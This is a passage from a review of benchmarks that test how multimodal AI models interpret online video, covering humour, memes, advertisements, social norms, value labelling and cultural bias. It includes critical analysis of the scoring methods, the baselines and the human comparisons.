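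Models also favoured words such as "scene", "screen" and "person" in their explanations, while people favoured "because", "instead" and "supposedly", the kind of words a writer needs to connect a cue with its meaning. Models reused stock phrases more, too. In a typical model explanation, 15% to 24% of the three-word sequences also appeared in their explanations of other clips, compared with 5% to 8% for people.

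Every clip in DrivelHub+ has a hidden meaning, and the prompt told the models to explain it, so the test can't measure how often a model would see satire in an ordinary cooking video. Moderators and researchers who search large collections need to know that false-alarm rate. They could measure it by adding videos with no hidden meaning and asking a neutral question.

### Missing cues and missing references

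Giving a model the cue in writing shows how much of its difficulty comes from failing to notice the cue in the video. *v-HUB* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,218 funny clips that don't rely on speech, 267 from Charlie Chaplin's silent films and the rest from the internet. Models explained the humour once from a human-written description and once from the silent video. A program then extracted the events from each explanation and calculated an F1 score for their overlap with those in the human explanation.

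Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.34 from the description and 0.18 from the video. InternVL3.5 fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Both models lost roughly half their score or more when they had to find the cues themselves. The descriptions helped considerably because annotators had included every detail needed for the joke. The details in a description probably matter, while a model watching the clip has to pick them out from everything else on the screen.

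The scores from descriptions also look low, but they are hard to interpret. Three annotators, one after another, added missing elements to each reference explanation, so a short answer that correctly explains the joke would still miss many of the listed events.

Models did better at choosing the right caption from five. Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly for 72.6% of clips when given the description and 66.6% when given the silent video. Guessing would give 20%. But the correct caption was always a "creative" one that added something imaginative, while the four wrong ones were descriptive captions from other videos. A model could therefore sometimes identify the correct caption by style alone. Testing models with only the captions would show how often this works.

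Sound supplied some of the missing cues. MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored 36.2% on the caption task without audio and 44.2% with it, even though Shi and colleagues had chosen clips whose humour is mainly visual.

A model may process all the sights and sounds in a clip and still miss a cultural reference. *AVMeme Exam* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,032 famous film lines, songs, tunes and sound effects that people reuse online. Twenty-seven researchers who had grown up in several countries chose clips they knew and used themselves, and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. One question asks how a student might jokingly use the wizard's line "You shall not pass", which becomes a pun about a difficult exam. The main version of the test has 846 questions because it excludes those that three models all guessed correctly from the text alone.

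The table shows what percentage of each type of question the best open-weight model and the best model overall answered correctly. Both models are from 2025 and received the video with its sound.

| Type of question | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| What the words say | 82.4 | 90.3 |
| Sound and musical style | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| Emotion | 70.7 | 84.5 |
| Situation and intent | 58.7 | 80.4 |
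| Why it is funny or popular | 49.4 | 75.3 |
| How people use it | 56.5 | 71.0 |
| Outside knowledge | 44.6 | 83.1 |
| All questions | 57.4 | 80.0 |

The two models differ most on outside knowledge, such as who performed a song or which film a line comes from. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have been trained on more online video and accompanying text. Gemini leads by 38.5 points on outside knowledge but by only 14.5 on how people use a clip, which a model cannot work out just from knowing where a line comes from.

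In another run, Jiang and colleagues told the models the name of each meme. Qwen3-Omni's score rose from 57.4% to 67.8%, so some of its errors came from not recognising the clip. The gain overstates the improvement in interpretation, because the name of a song or character sometimes gives away the answer to a factual question.

Longer reasoning helped Gemini 3 Pro identify clips but not interpret them. With sound alone, its score on outside knowledge rose from 68.8% to 77.9%. With sound and video, its scores on situation and humour did not change, and its score on how people use a clip fell by about a point.

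Twenty frequent internet users, half native English speakers and half native Chinese speakers, also took the test. Each answered about 37 questions on clips that were in their own language or had no words. On clips they already knew, they did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 points higher than that model on the main test, so it probably outperforms a typical person on this kind of question. Neither the participants nor the models had to explain anything in their own words.

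Gemini 3 Pro's results also varied by language, from 92.2% for Japanese clips to 56.1% for Persian ones, with English at 85.8%. The Persian figure comes from only about 40 clips, so its margin of error is wide. Even so, an average of 80% would be a poor guide to how well the model interprets Persian memes.

### What the maker intended

Most answer keys record what annotators think a video's maker meant, because the maker was not asked. *AdsQA* (Long, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is based on 1,544 advertisements, averaging 53 seconds, with descriptions of the theme and creative idea that were usually written by the advertisement's creator. AI agents drafted questions and answers from the videos and these descriptions, and people checked the drafts and kept 37% of them. The final 7,859 questions cover an advertisement's visual ideas, the emotion it evokes, its message, its methods of persuasion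 and its audience.

GPT-4o grades the free-text answers. Under strict scoring, an answer counts as correct only if it includes every element of the reference answer. Relaxed scoring gives half a point for a partial match.

Five people who saw only the advertisements and the questions scored 51.3% under strict scoring and 71.4% under relaxed scoring. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 35.9% and 60.7%. The human scores are low partly because answers had to be complete, but viewers may also miss some of what a creator intends. If a company wants to know how the public will interpret an advertisement, viewers' responses would make a better answer key than the creator's description.

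Gemini fell furthest behind people in explaining methods of persuasion, such as visual metaphor or deliberate exaggeration. It scored 29.3% under strict scoring, compared with 57.5% for people. A correct answer to these questions must explain how a particular image serves the message, so naming the product and slogan is not enough. The gap was smaller for questions about the message itself, where Gemini scored 40.4% and people scored 57.1%, perhaps because advertisements often state their message in words.

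Gemini scored slightly higher than people on evoked emotion (44.0% versus 39.4%), but the samples are small. The five people answered the same 200 questions, of which perhaps 20 were about emotion, while Gemini answered a different sample of 600. The published GPT-4o score of 29.4% is weak evidence of how well that model interprets video, because GPT-4o worked from captions that another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had written.

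*MARS2 2025 Challenge on Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports on a competition that used 555 of the advertisements. It describes models overlooking subtle visual details and failing to connect them with the theme and creative intent, the same two difficulties that appear in the animated portrait.

Training on a few hundred examples can help a little, depending on the method. Long and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 500 questions about other advertisements. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from their grades, raised its relaxed score from 41.0% to 44.9%. Ordinary training on the same reference answers lowered the score to 38.8%, perhaps because the model learned to imitate their style.

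### Naming the device and the value

A model may explain a video well and still put it in the wrong category. *ViMU* tests both skills on 588 videos from platforms such as YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok, with four questions per video (2,352 in total). One question asks for a free-text interpretation, and another asks which evidence supports it. The other two ask the model to select every rhetorical device and every social value signal that applies, each from five broad categories.

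Li and Wang tested 16 models, the newest from March 2026. The table shows percentage scores for six of them and for guessing one option at random.

| Model | Open interpretation | Evidence | Rhetorical devices | Social value signals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 65.27 | 59.63 | 33.21 | 29.51 | 46.91 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 57.62 | 63.84 | 34.91 | 28.73 | 46.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.80 | 60.28 | 38.18 | 22.40 | 45.91 |
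| GPT-5.2 | 73.15 | 67.83 | 16.55 | 21.15 | 44.67 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 62.54 | 52.80 | 33.63 | 28.26 | 44.31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.19 | 64.45 | 4.17 | 11.77 | 36.64 |
| One option at random | – | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |

GPT-5.2 gave the best interpretations but did poorly on both category tasks, while o4-mini had the highest average. Li and Wang conclude that a model can be good at general interpretation without precisely understanding rhetoric and social stance. That may be true, but the scoring rule exaggerates the contrast.

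As on the evidence question, one wrong selection reduces the score to zero, and an incomplete answer earns partial credit. If k of the five options are correct, a random choice of one option is right with probability k/5 and then earns 1/k, so its expected score is

(k / 5) × (1 / k) = 1/5,

or 20%, whatever the value of k. Six of the 16 models scored below this for rhetorical devices, and eleven scored below it for value signals. A model that understood nothing could have beaten them by choosing one option at random each time. Their low scores must come partly from how many options they select. A model also gets zero if it follows the instruction to return an empty list when nothing seems clearly supported.

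The same arithmetic makes the better scores less impressive. Always selecting the same category earns 20% on average across the five categories, so always selecting the most common one earns at least 20%, and much more if that category is very common. Li and Wang do not report that baseline, so it is unclear how much of Qwen3.5-27B's 38.18% reflects understanding of the individual videos.

They also report no human score, and people might find the task hard too. Suppose that two of the five options are correct, and that a person agrees with the key on each option with probability q, independently of the others. The person avoids all three wrong options with probability q³ and selects an average share q of the two right ones, so the expected score is

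q³ × q = q⁴.

Someone who agrees with the answer key on 80% of the options would score only 41%, and someone who agrees on 70% would score 24%. By this rough calculation, GPT-5.2's score of 21.15% for value signals corresponds to agreement on about 68% of the options. That is poor, since tossing a coin for each option would give about 50%, but it doesn't mean the model understood only a fifth of the videos.

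The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals because it doesn't depend on the all-or-nothing rule. Most models selected "emotional attitude" more often than it appeared in the answer key, and "identity or ideological signaling" less often. For rhetorical devices, many models overused "literal or direct" and underused "implicit or coded social framing". Li and Wang interpret this as a tendency to fall back on safe, general categories. In the stage-show clip, this would mean reporting an unpleasant mood but missing the allusion to Nazism, which a moderator would need to know about.

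The categories may account for some of these errors. "Emotional attitude" includes discomfort, annoyance and aversion, which a reasonable viewer could find in almost any mocking video. "Identity or ideological signaling" combines political signals with sexual implication and a catch-all "other" group, so someone who notices a sexual joke is unlikely to think of calling it ideological.

Li and Wang repeated the two tasks with definitions that list what each category covers, including sexual implication. The pattern barely changed, so confusing category names can't fully explain it. The models may miss coded meanings, or the answer key may contain judgments that people would dispute even with the definitions. Asking several people to label the videos without seeing GPT-5.4's draft labels would help distinguish these possibilities. Until then, the category totals are weak evidence that the models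 understand implied meaning poorly, and their underuse of political and coded meanings is somewhat stronger evidence that they miss those meanings.

### What a model holds but does not write

A model might contain the information needed to interpret a video and still write a bad explanation. Wang and colleagues tested for this information with a retrieval task that requires no writing. They gave each model the 1,000 DrivelHub+ clips and the 1,000 human explanations separately, and extracted an internal vector for each clip and each explanation. For each explanation, they ranked all the clips by how closely their vectors matched the direction of the explanation's vector. The main score is how often a correct clip ranked first. Random guessing would achieve this 0.1% of the time.

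Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which was not built for this task, ranked a correct clip first for 18.2% of explanations. LCO-Omni-7B, which starts from the same model but has had contrastive training, did so for 83.5%. Contrastive training moves the vectors of matching items closer together and those of mismatched items further apart. On the reverse task, finding the explanation for a given clip, the two models scored 16.6% and 79.1%.

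Wang and colleagues infer that the original model already represents something about the implied meaning, and that contrastive training reorganises its vectors so that a simple search can find it. The 18.2% shows that the original vectors connect many clips with their explanations, but not necessarily through the hidden point. The explanation of the portrait clip mentions an artist, a portrait and a sheet of paper, and few of the other 999 clips are likely to show those things, so a system could match the two without understanding why the paper turns. Some of the later success may also come from what the model learned during contrastive training.

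Individual clips give this objection some support. In one, someone confesses to having type 1 diabetes, and the reply treats "type 1" as an instruction to press a key. LCO-Omni-7B ranked the right explanation first when given the clip, but ranked the clip 168th when given the explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation is too general, since many jokes take a phrase literally, whereas the clip contains unusual on-screen text. They discuss only four such cases and treat the idea as tentative. If they are right, the search depends heavily on distinctive content, which may not be what makes the clip funny.

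The test, which compares vectors, can also miss information a model has about the clips. Qwen3-Omni wrote the best explanations of any model tested on DrivelHub+, yet it ranked a correct clip first for only 0.5% of explanations.

A fairer test would offer two explanations of the same clip that mention the same objects. For the portrait, one would say that the artist turns the paper because the man is too wide, and the other that the man dislikes the finished picture. Researchers could train a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to choose the correct explanation, without changing the model, and test it on clips not used in training. If the classifier chose correctly on clips that the model explains wrongly, the vectors would contain information about the implied meaning that is missing from the model's explanations.

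## Identifying social norms and values

*The Value of Nothing* (Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok video in which a gaming influencer who has never played tennis tries to return serves from Taylor Fritz, a top professional. The influencer misses one after another, swearing and giggling, until he returns the 47th.

One question for a model is whether his behaviour follows a social norm. Swearing after a missed shot breaks the etiquette of a tournament, but probably not that of a joke challenge between two willing people. Another question is which values the video expresses. The researchers' annotators decided that it endorses achievement, because he keeps trying, and that it goes against "face", the wish to protect one's public image, because he humiliates himself. Researchers can also ask whether the model likes the video, to learn about the model's own preferences.

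None of these answers can be inferred from the others. The influencer could follow every rule of tennis etiquette and still look ridiculous, so knowing that he broke no norm does not show which values are involved. A model may report liking the video only because it favours sport, and a model that reports disliking it could still label the values correctly.

### Whether someone followed a norm

*VideoNorms* tests whether models can tell if characters in American and Chinese television shows follow or break a social norm. For each of its 542 items, the model receives a 15-second clip, a transcript and a norm, such as shaking hands when introduced in an American business setting. In a harder version, the model must also give verbal evidence, such as a quoted phrase, and nonverbal evidence, such as a gesture or a glance. Both versions supply the norm, so neither tests whether a model would notice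 the relevant norm by itself.

Varimalla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives each model's macro F1 on the simple task, with margins of about six points for most models, and its average evidence score on the harder task, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | American clips, F1 | Chinese clips, F1 | American evidence, verbal / nonverbal | Chinese evidence, verbal / nonverbal |
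|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 71.5 | 56.4 | 2.93 / 2.20 | 3.06 / 2.61 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 69.4 | 58.8 | 2.86 / 2.18 | 2.96 / 2.29 |
| Qwen2-VL | 68.5 | 61.4 | 2.99 / 2.15 | 2.80 / 2.31 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.8 | 64.9 | 2.82 / 2.18 | 2.78 / 2.23 |
| InternVL3 | 57.7 | 37.5 | 3.08 / 2.41 | 3.26 / 2.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.4 | 43.3 | 2.83 / 2.10 | 3.09 / 2.29 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 39.0 | 45.3 | 2.37 / 2.14 | 1.96 / 1.64 |
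| Always "adherence" | 38.9 | 45.3 | – | – |

LLaVA-Next-Video probably answered "adherence" nearly every time, since it scored almost exactly what a model would get by always giving that answer. Its score on the American clips rose to 60.8 when it also had to give evidence. On the Chinese clips, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL scored lower than a model that always answered "adherence" would, most likely because they reported too many violations. Larger models were not clearly better. The versions of InternVL3.5 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 64.1, 71.5 and 69.7 on the American clips.

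The F1 scores for the two countries are not directly comparable because violations are twice as common in the American clips. Varimalla and colleagues therefore used a regression to predict whether a model answers an item correctly, controlling for the model, the show, the broad type of norm and the item's difficulty. When the characters had followed the norm, the odds of a correct answer were 57% higher for American clips (p = 0.006).

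Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If a model is right about 70% of such Chinese clips, its odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. For American clips they would be

1.57 × 2.33 = 3.66, and 3.66 / (1 + 3.66) ≈ 79%.

The gap in percentage points depends on the model's score on Chinese clips. A model that scores 50% on Chinese clips would score 61% on American ones, and a model that scores 90% would score 93%.

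Because the task has only two answers, every error on a followed norm is a wrongly reported violation. In the 70% example, the model would make this error in 30 of 100 Chinese clips where people followed the norm, compared with 21 of 100 American ones. Varimalla and colleagues found no such gap for violations, but the test contains only about 46 Chinese violations and 99 American ones, so it could easily miss a real difference.

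The cause of the gap is unclear. Each show belongs to one country, so the regression cannot fully separate the effect of the country from the choice of shows. The mix of norms also differs, with expressing criticism accounting for 33.7% of the American items and 7.1% of the Chinese ones, and the regression adjusts for this using only four broad types of norm. The Chinese answer key may also be less certain, since annotators disagreed about it more often.

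The weaker scores for nonverbal evidence are easier to interpret. An answer gets 1 or 2 if it misses the relevant cues, 3 if it identifies them without explaining them, and 4 or 5 if it interprets them as the annotators did. No model averaged 3 in either country, even though the researchers scored only answers with the correct label. A reviewer therefore has more reason to trust a model's account of the dialogue than its account of the body language. Six of the seven models scored slightly higher for nonverbal evidence on the Chinese clips, so there is little sign that Chinese gestures caused the gap in labels.

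Scripted television also limits what the scores mean. Varimalla and colleagues argue that it reflects cultural expectations, and they chose comedies partly because characters break norms for comic effect. But scriptwriters make these breaches obvious, while in real life people may be unsure whether a guest has been rude. The clips came from short excerpts on YouTube, where uploaders tend to choose memorable scenes. The three annotators for each country were all graduates aged 25 to 29, so a good score means that a model agrees with a few young graduates about social norms in television scenes.

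### Choosing what to do next

Recognising a breach is different from knowing how to behave, especially when norms conflict. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests the latter with 1,853 questions about 1,077 unscripted videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and then the best justification, and scores only if both are correct. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of cooperation conflicts with the need to keep a safe distance. The best answer is to reach dry ground first, then help.

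Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models tested, scored 53.7%, compared with 92.4% for people. Given only the text of the questions, it scored 22.1%, slightly less than the 25.3% it would have scored by always choosing the same option. The text-only score is low partly because Rezaei and colleagues had removed questions that a language model could answer without the video.

Rezaei and colleagues also asked models to mark every action that would be acceptable, even if it was not the best. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices overlapped less with the human selections than Qwen2.5-VL's did (56.7% against 62.8%). The best model for a robot that must choose one action might therefore differ from the best model for a moderator who must decide what to tolerate.

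The models seem to misjudge norms more often than they misperceive the video. In 100 tasks that Rezaei and colleagues examined, failures of reasoning about norms made up more than 70% of the errors and failures of perception less than 25%. This breakdown relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers, but a second experiment gives it some support. When GPT-4o received five solved examples from similar situations, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, whereas random examples raised it only to 41.3%. The examples added no information about what was in the video, so the model must have lacked guidance about what to do.

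All the annotators lived in the United States, although the footage covers a range of cultures. A model may therefore lose points for choosing to stand closer to a stranger than an American would like, even if that distance is normal where the video was filmed. The models also received no sound, so they could not detect an apology or a request for help unless it was visible.

### Norms in still pictures

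*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 countries, but uses still images. The benchmark has 3,272 pairs of pictures that differ in one culturally important detail. In a pair from Japan, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi fish in one picture and three in the other. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death, while three has no particular meaning. The model is told the country, sees one picture at a time and classifies the behaviour as meaningful, offensive or neutral there. It earns a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly.

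Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 25.3%, followed by the small open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 23.0% and GPT-5.2 with 22.7%. Random guessing would score 11%. The pair rule produces lower scores than grading each picture separately would, but it reveals when a model ignores the detail. The two pictures in a pair always have different labels, so a model that gives both the same answer scores zero on that pair.

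Models did worst on offensive behaviour, the category a moderator would care about most. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of 58.7 for culturally meaningful behaviour and 13.8 for offensive behaviour.

Replacing the picture with a written description raised GPT-5.2's score to 45.3%. The descriptions were the prompts used to create or find the pictures, so they named the detail that mattered, such as chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice. Even with that help, the model failed on more than half of the pairs, so it must often have lacked knowledge of the norm or failed to apply it.

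Training on 64,000 other synthetic pictures with explanations raised the score of the small Qwen3-VL-4B from 14.9% to 27.7%, above that of Gemini 3 Flash. Only 7.2% of the test pairs use ordinary photographs, and models did worse on these than on the generated ones. With video, a model must also find the moment when the plate appears.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Most attempts to label values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which is much more detailed than the five broad value signals in *ViMU*. According to Epstein and colleagues, Schwartz identified ten values in 1992 from a questionnaire that 9,140 teachers and students in 20 countries completed. A later version of the theory has 19 values, based on 6,059 people in ten countries.

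The values form a circle in which neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values tend to conflict. The circle has four main regions, with three values on the borders between them.

| Region | Values | Opposite region |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power over resources | Self-transcendence |
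| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, obeying rules, avoiding upsetting others | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, equality and justice, nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |
| On the borders | Hedonism, face, humility | – |

Mistaking achievement for caring, which is on the opposite side of the circle, is a more serious error than mistaking it for power over people, which is next to it. Standard accuracy scores count the two errors equally. A fairer score could count the steps around the circle between the model's answer and the correct value.

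But the circle describes how people rank their own goals, and a single video can express goals from opposite sides of it. A contest to raise money for a hospital can celebrate both winning and caring, so a model shouldn't rule out one value just because it has detected the opposite one.

Some researchers think Schwartz's list of 19 values fits social media poorly. *The expression of values on social media* (2025), which analysed TikTok videos about the football World Cup in Qatar, argues that older typologies miss values to do with communication itself. It adds informing, influencing, bonding and expressing oneself. For example, an influencer may post his tennis failures mainly to feel close to his followers, a motive that none of the 19 values quite covers.

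### From video to value label

Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues compared two ways of labelling videos with Schwartz's values. In the direct method, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, watches the video and names the values. In the two-step method, it first turns the video into a script and then labels the script. For the tennis video, the second method works like this:

1. The model writes down the setting, actions, speech and captions in order. A transcript alone would contain the opening challenge and a lot of swearing. The pictures add the missed balls and the captions that count the serves.
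2. The model reads the script alongside definitions and examples of all 19 values. "Can I, a person who's never played tennis, return one?" is evidence for achievement, defined as success by social standards. The repeated misses in front of an audience are evidence about face.
3. It gives each value a direction: 1 if the video expresses or pursues the value, −1 if it contradicts or hinders it, and 0 if the value is absent. The human annotators gave achievement 1, face −1 and everything else 0.
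4. The researchers convert the 19 directions into 38 yes-or-no labels, one for each value endorsed and one for each value "confronted". This video has two positive labels and 36 negative ones.

It can be harder to decide whether a value is endorsed or confronted than to identify the value. The influencer pursues success, which counts as endorsing achievement, but Fritz's serves hinder him, which by the same definitions could count as confronting it. Annotators can choose only one, and they seem to have judged by his aim. A model that judged by the result might choose −1 (confronting) and be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

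Irony causes a similar difficulty. If a video mocks bragging by showing someone brag about a rented sports car, the script contains plenty of evidence of wealth, and only the tone reveals that the video opposes it.

### How often the value labels are right

The full dataset contains 885 videos from 91 influencers popular with children and teenagers. Two trained annotators labelled each video and a third resolved their differences. This produced 2,933 value labels, about three per video. Agreement was 0.77 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed to stay stable when one label is much more common than the others. Since about 83% of the possible labels are "absent", much of that agreement may be about values that neither annotator saw in a video.

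The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, weighted by how common each value is. RoBERTa and Longformer are older language models that the researchers trained on the labelled scripts.

| Method | Endorsed values | Confronted values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, directly from video | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, through a script | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa, from scripts | 0.42 | 0.38 |
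| Longformer, from scripts | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Longformer's score of 0.34 is a useful baseline because it required no understanding. The detailed results show that the model assigned nearly every endorsed value to nearly every video. Gemini's 0.48 is therefore a real but modest improvement on this baseline.

Writing a script first helped mainly with confronted values. Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues conclude that the model makes fine distinctions more easily in text. But the script can omit the point of a video. In one absurd video, an influencer playing charades pretends to drive and seems to float around the room, bumping into furniture, but the script left out the floating. The researchers acknowledge that newer models might do better working directly from video, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now more than two years old.

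Anyone who wants to know how common a value is needs the precision and recall behind these scores. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. Dividing one by the other shows how far the model's count is from the truth:

reported cases / true cases = recall / precision.

For endorsed hedonism, the two-step method had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.23, so it reported about four times as many pleasure-seeking videos as the annotators did. For confronted caring, recall was 0.17 and precision 0.68, so it reported only a quarter as many videos as they did. A researcher relying on these counts would overestimate how often influencers promote pleasure and underestimate how often they are unkind. The count for achievement was much closer, at about 1.3 times the annotators' count.

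A researcher could estimate these ratios from human labels for a few hundred videos and use them to correct the totals. The correction would not fix individual labels, and it might fail for other kinds of video. Three out of four labels marking a video as endorsing hedonism would still be wrong, so a parent could not rely on such a label to judge a particular video.

### Profiles of whole accounts

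Many studies compare creators rather than individual videos. *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (Ancis, Fire and Tarshish, 2026) presents a method for doing this and applies it to 9,852 TikTok videos from 16 creators active in Jewish advocacy and opposition to antisemitism. The method measures themes and communication strategies, which are related to values but distinct from them.

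The method has five stages. It collects each account's videos, then turns every video into a text document that combines the caption, a transcript and descriptions of frames taken once a second. GPT-5.1 reads the document, answers fixed questions, such as whether the video uses humour, and writes its own short labels. The method then uses a list of keywords to group those labels into seven themes. Finally, it calculates the share of each creator's videos that have each feature and averages those shares across creators.

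In a 19-second Passover greeting, for example, the speaker talks about ancestors who escaped slavery. A frame near the end shows a Star of David necklace and a shirt that says "Happy Passover". GPT-5.1 wrote 11 labels, including "Exodus slavery narrative", and the video was assigned by keyword to Jewish identity and to historical memory.

Averaging by creator matters because one account supplied almost a third of the 7,311 videos that Ancis and colleagues kept for analysis. Of these videos, 57.3% responded to current events, but the figure fell to 46.4% when every creator counted equally.

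Two experts with doctoral-level training in psychology labeled a sample of 100 videos without seeing the model's answers. On the six yes-or-no questions, the model's average kappa with the experts was 0.40, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.42. Ancis and colleagues describe this as expert-level agreement. The gap is wider in raw percentages, with the model agreeing with the experts on about 75% of answers and the experts agreeing with each other on 85%. The kappas are closer because the experts said "yes" less often than the model, which raises the agreement expected between the experts by chance.

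The model also labelled far more of the sample educational than the experts did, at 61% compared with 9% for one expert and 22% for the other. The experts had definitions and worked examples, while the model had only brief questions, so a fuller prompt might help. Agreement was much better on humour, with kappas of 0.58 and 0.70 between the model and each expert, and 0.71 between the two experts.

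The model rated emotional intensity at about twice the experts' level, but its ranking of the creators correlated with theirs at 0.67 and 0.50. The correlations for individual videos were lower, at 0.55 and 0.34. The method is therefore better for judging which of two creators is more emotional than for measuring how emotional either one is.

The frame descriptions contributed little to these results. Removing them left the average kappa at 0.40, while removing the transcript lowered it to 0.36. Most questions concern what people say. A study of clothing or symbols would probably depend more on the frames.

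Researchers could adapt the method to values by replacing its questions with Schwartz's definitions and asking whether the video endorses or opposes each value. They would then have to validate it again, because good agreement on humour is weak evidence that the model could distinguish a video with the theme "Jewish identity" that endorses tradition from one that makes fun of it.

### What the model itself prefers

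In *Value-Spectrum*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead examine which values models themselves favour when browsing social media. They collected 50,191 short videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram but kept only one screenshot of each, taken two seconds after the start. For each of Schwartz's original ten values, they chose keywords, such as "handshake" for universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and retrieved matching screenshots. They then asked each model whether it liked the content, yes or no, and used the percentage of "yes" answers as the score.

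Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded favorably to 70% of the pictures representing universalism but 34% of those representing stimulation. For GPT-4o, the figures were 90% and 56%. Gemini 2.0 Flash responded favorably to at least 82% of the pictures for every value, which may reflect broadly positive preferences or a tendency to answer yes. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was highest for universalism and benevolence, at about 73%, with tradition less than a percentage point lower. It was lowest for stimulation, at 55%.

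Each score appears to be based on 50 pictures, five for each of ten keywords. With so few pictures, two scores need to differ by roughly 15 to 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Claude's unfavorable responses to stimulation meet that threshold, but most of the smaller differences do not.

Liking a picture also may not mean favouring a value. A model may reject a picture of a stunt because it looks dangerous, or accept a holiday photo because the beach is pretty. Human raters judged that 90.4% of a sample of screenshots represented the main content of their videos, but a screenshot can show the subject without showing the attitude towards it. Two seconds into the tennis video, the influencer is probably still introducing Fritz, and nothing has yet happened to his public image.

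The models' preferences change with the input and the instructions. When Li and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions written by the same model, the preferences of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed noticeably, while GPT-4o's stayed more consistent. Several models also adopted a persona's preferences when told to.

Yadav, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words*, gave three LLaVA models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, along with either a country's name or a still picture of something typical of it, such as its food or a landmark. They compared the models' answers with those of people in that country. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, using pictures instead of the name changed a country's average score by no more than 0.03, although scores on some individual topics changed much more. This comparison measures how well a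 model imitates survey respondents, but it does not test whether the model can identify the values expressed in a video.

A model's preferences would affect its labelling if it tended to report the values it favours. There is only limited evidence on whether this happens. Gemini 1.5 Pro greatly overcounted hedonism in the TikTok videos, but hedonism was the value that its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured least in *Value-Spectrum*. Preference therefore probably doesn't explain that error, though the two versions may differ. A proper test would ask one model which values appear in a set of full videos and whether it likes those videos, then check whether it wrongly reports the values it favours more often than the others.

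## Measuring and reducing cultural bias

A model is culturally biased if its accuracy, or the direction of its errors, varies systematically with the culture of the video, the people shown or the intended viewers. For example, East Asian viewers tend to associate white lanterns with funerals, while other viewers may find them peaceful or festive. A model labelling the mood of lantern scenes might be right about 70% of American scenes but only 50% of Chinese ones, with errors in no particular direction. It might instead repeatedly label Chinese mourning scenes festive, which would inflate a count of festive videos. It might also label a Black mourner "angry" and a white mourner "sad" in otherwise identical scenes.

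Each problem needs its own test. To find lower accuracy, researchers compare scores between cultures, after allowing for how easy each set of questions is to answer by guessing. To find errors that favor certain labels, they compare how often the model and people give each label. To find a stereotype, they change the person shown and keep everything else fixed.

The strongest evidence on culture-specific emotion comes from still images and text. The main video tests cover cultural facts, memes and social norms, but not how different audiences feel about the same footage. Gaps in cultural knowledge probably carry over to video, because video-language models process a clip as a series of still frames. A model that doesn't connect white lanterns with mourning in a photograph is unlikely to do so in a video frame. The gaps may be larger or smaller in video, since music, speech or the next shot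 can supply the answer or mislead the model further.

### Where the bias comes from

Models learn about a culture mainly from what people have posted about it, and some events get far more attention than others. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to name the cultural event in 77 still pictures of fire. Claude 4 Sonnet identified the event in every picture of Burning Man, Guy Fawkes Night and the Spanish festival Las Fallas. It failed on every picture of the Yi people's Torch Festival in China, Sadeh in Iran and Samhuinn in Scotland. An event's fame online may therefore matter more than whether it is Western, although some festivals had only a handful of pictures.

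The wrong answers also tended to be famous festivals. Two Qwen2.5-VL models mistook wildfires for Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man. Being asked which cultural event the picture showed encouraged this mistake, but GPT-4o recognised all ten emergencies under the same prompt.

The language of the prompt is another source of error. A model may follow instructions less well in some languages, which lowers its accuracy. If the translation of an emotion word has a narrower meaning than the original, the model may choose that emotion too rarely, which biases its answers toward other emotions.

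Transcription can introduce bias before the model interprets anything. In *You Have a Face for Radio*, Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) used lip-sync software to combine 150 English recordings with photographs of 500 people, then counted the wrong, missing and added words in each transcript. For clean recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 10.8 errors per 100 words with Indian accents and 8.4 with American ones. With background chatter, it made 39.2 and 23.6. Volunteers recorded themselves reading different sentences, so recording quality may explain part of the gap.

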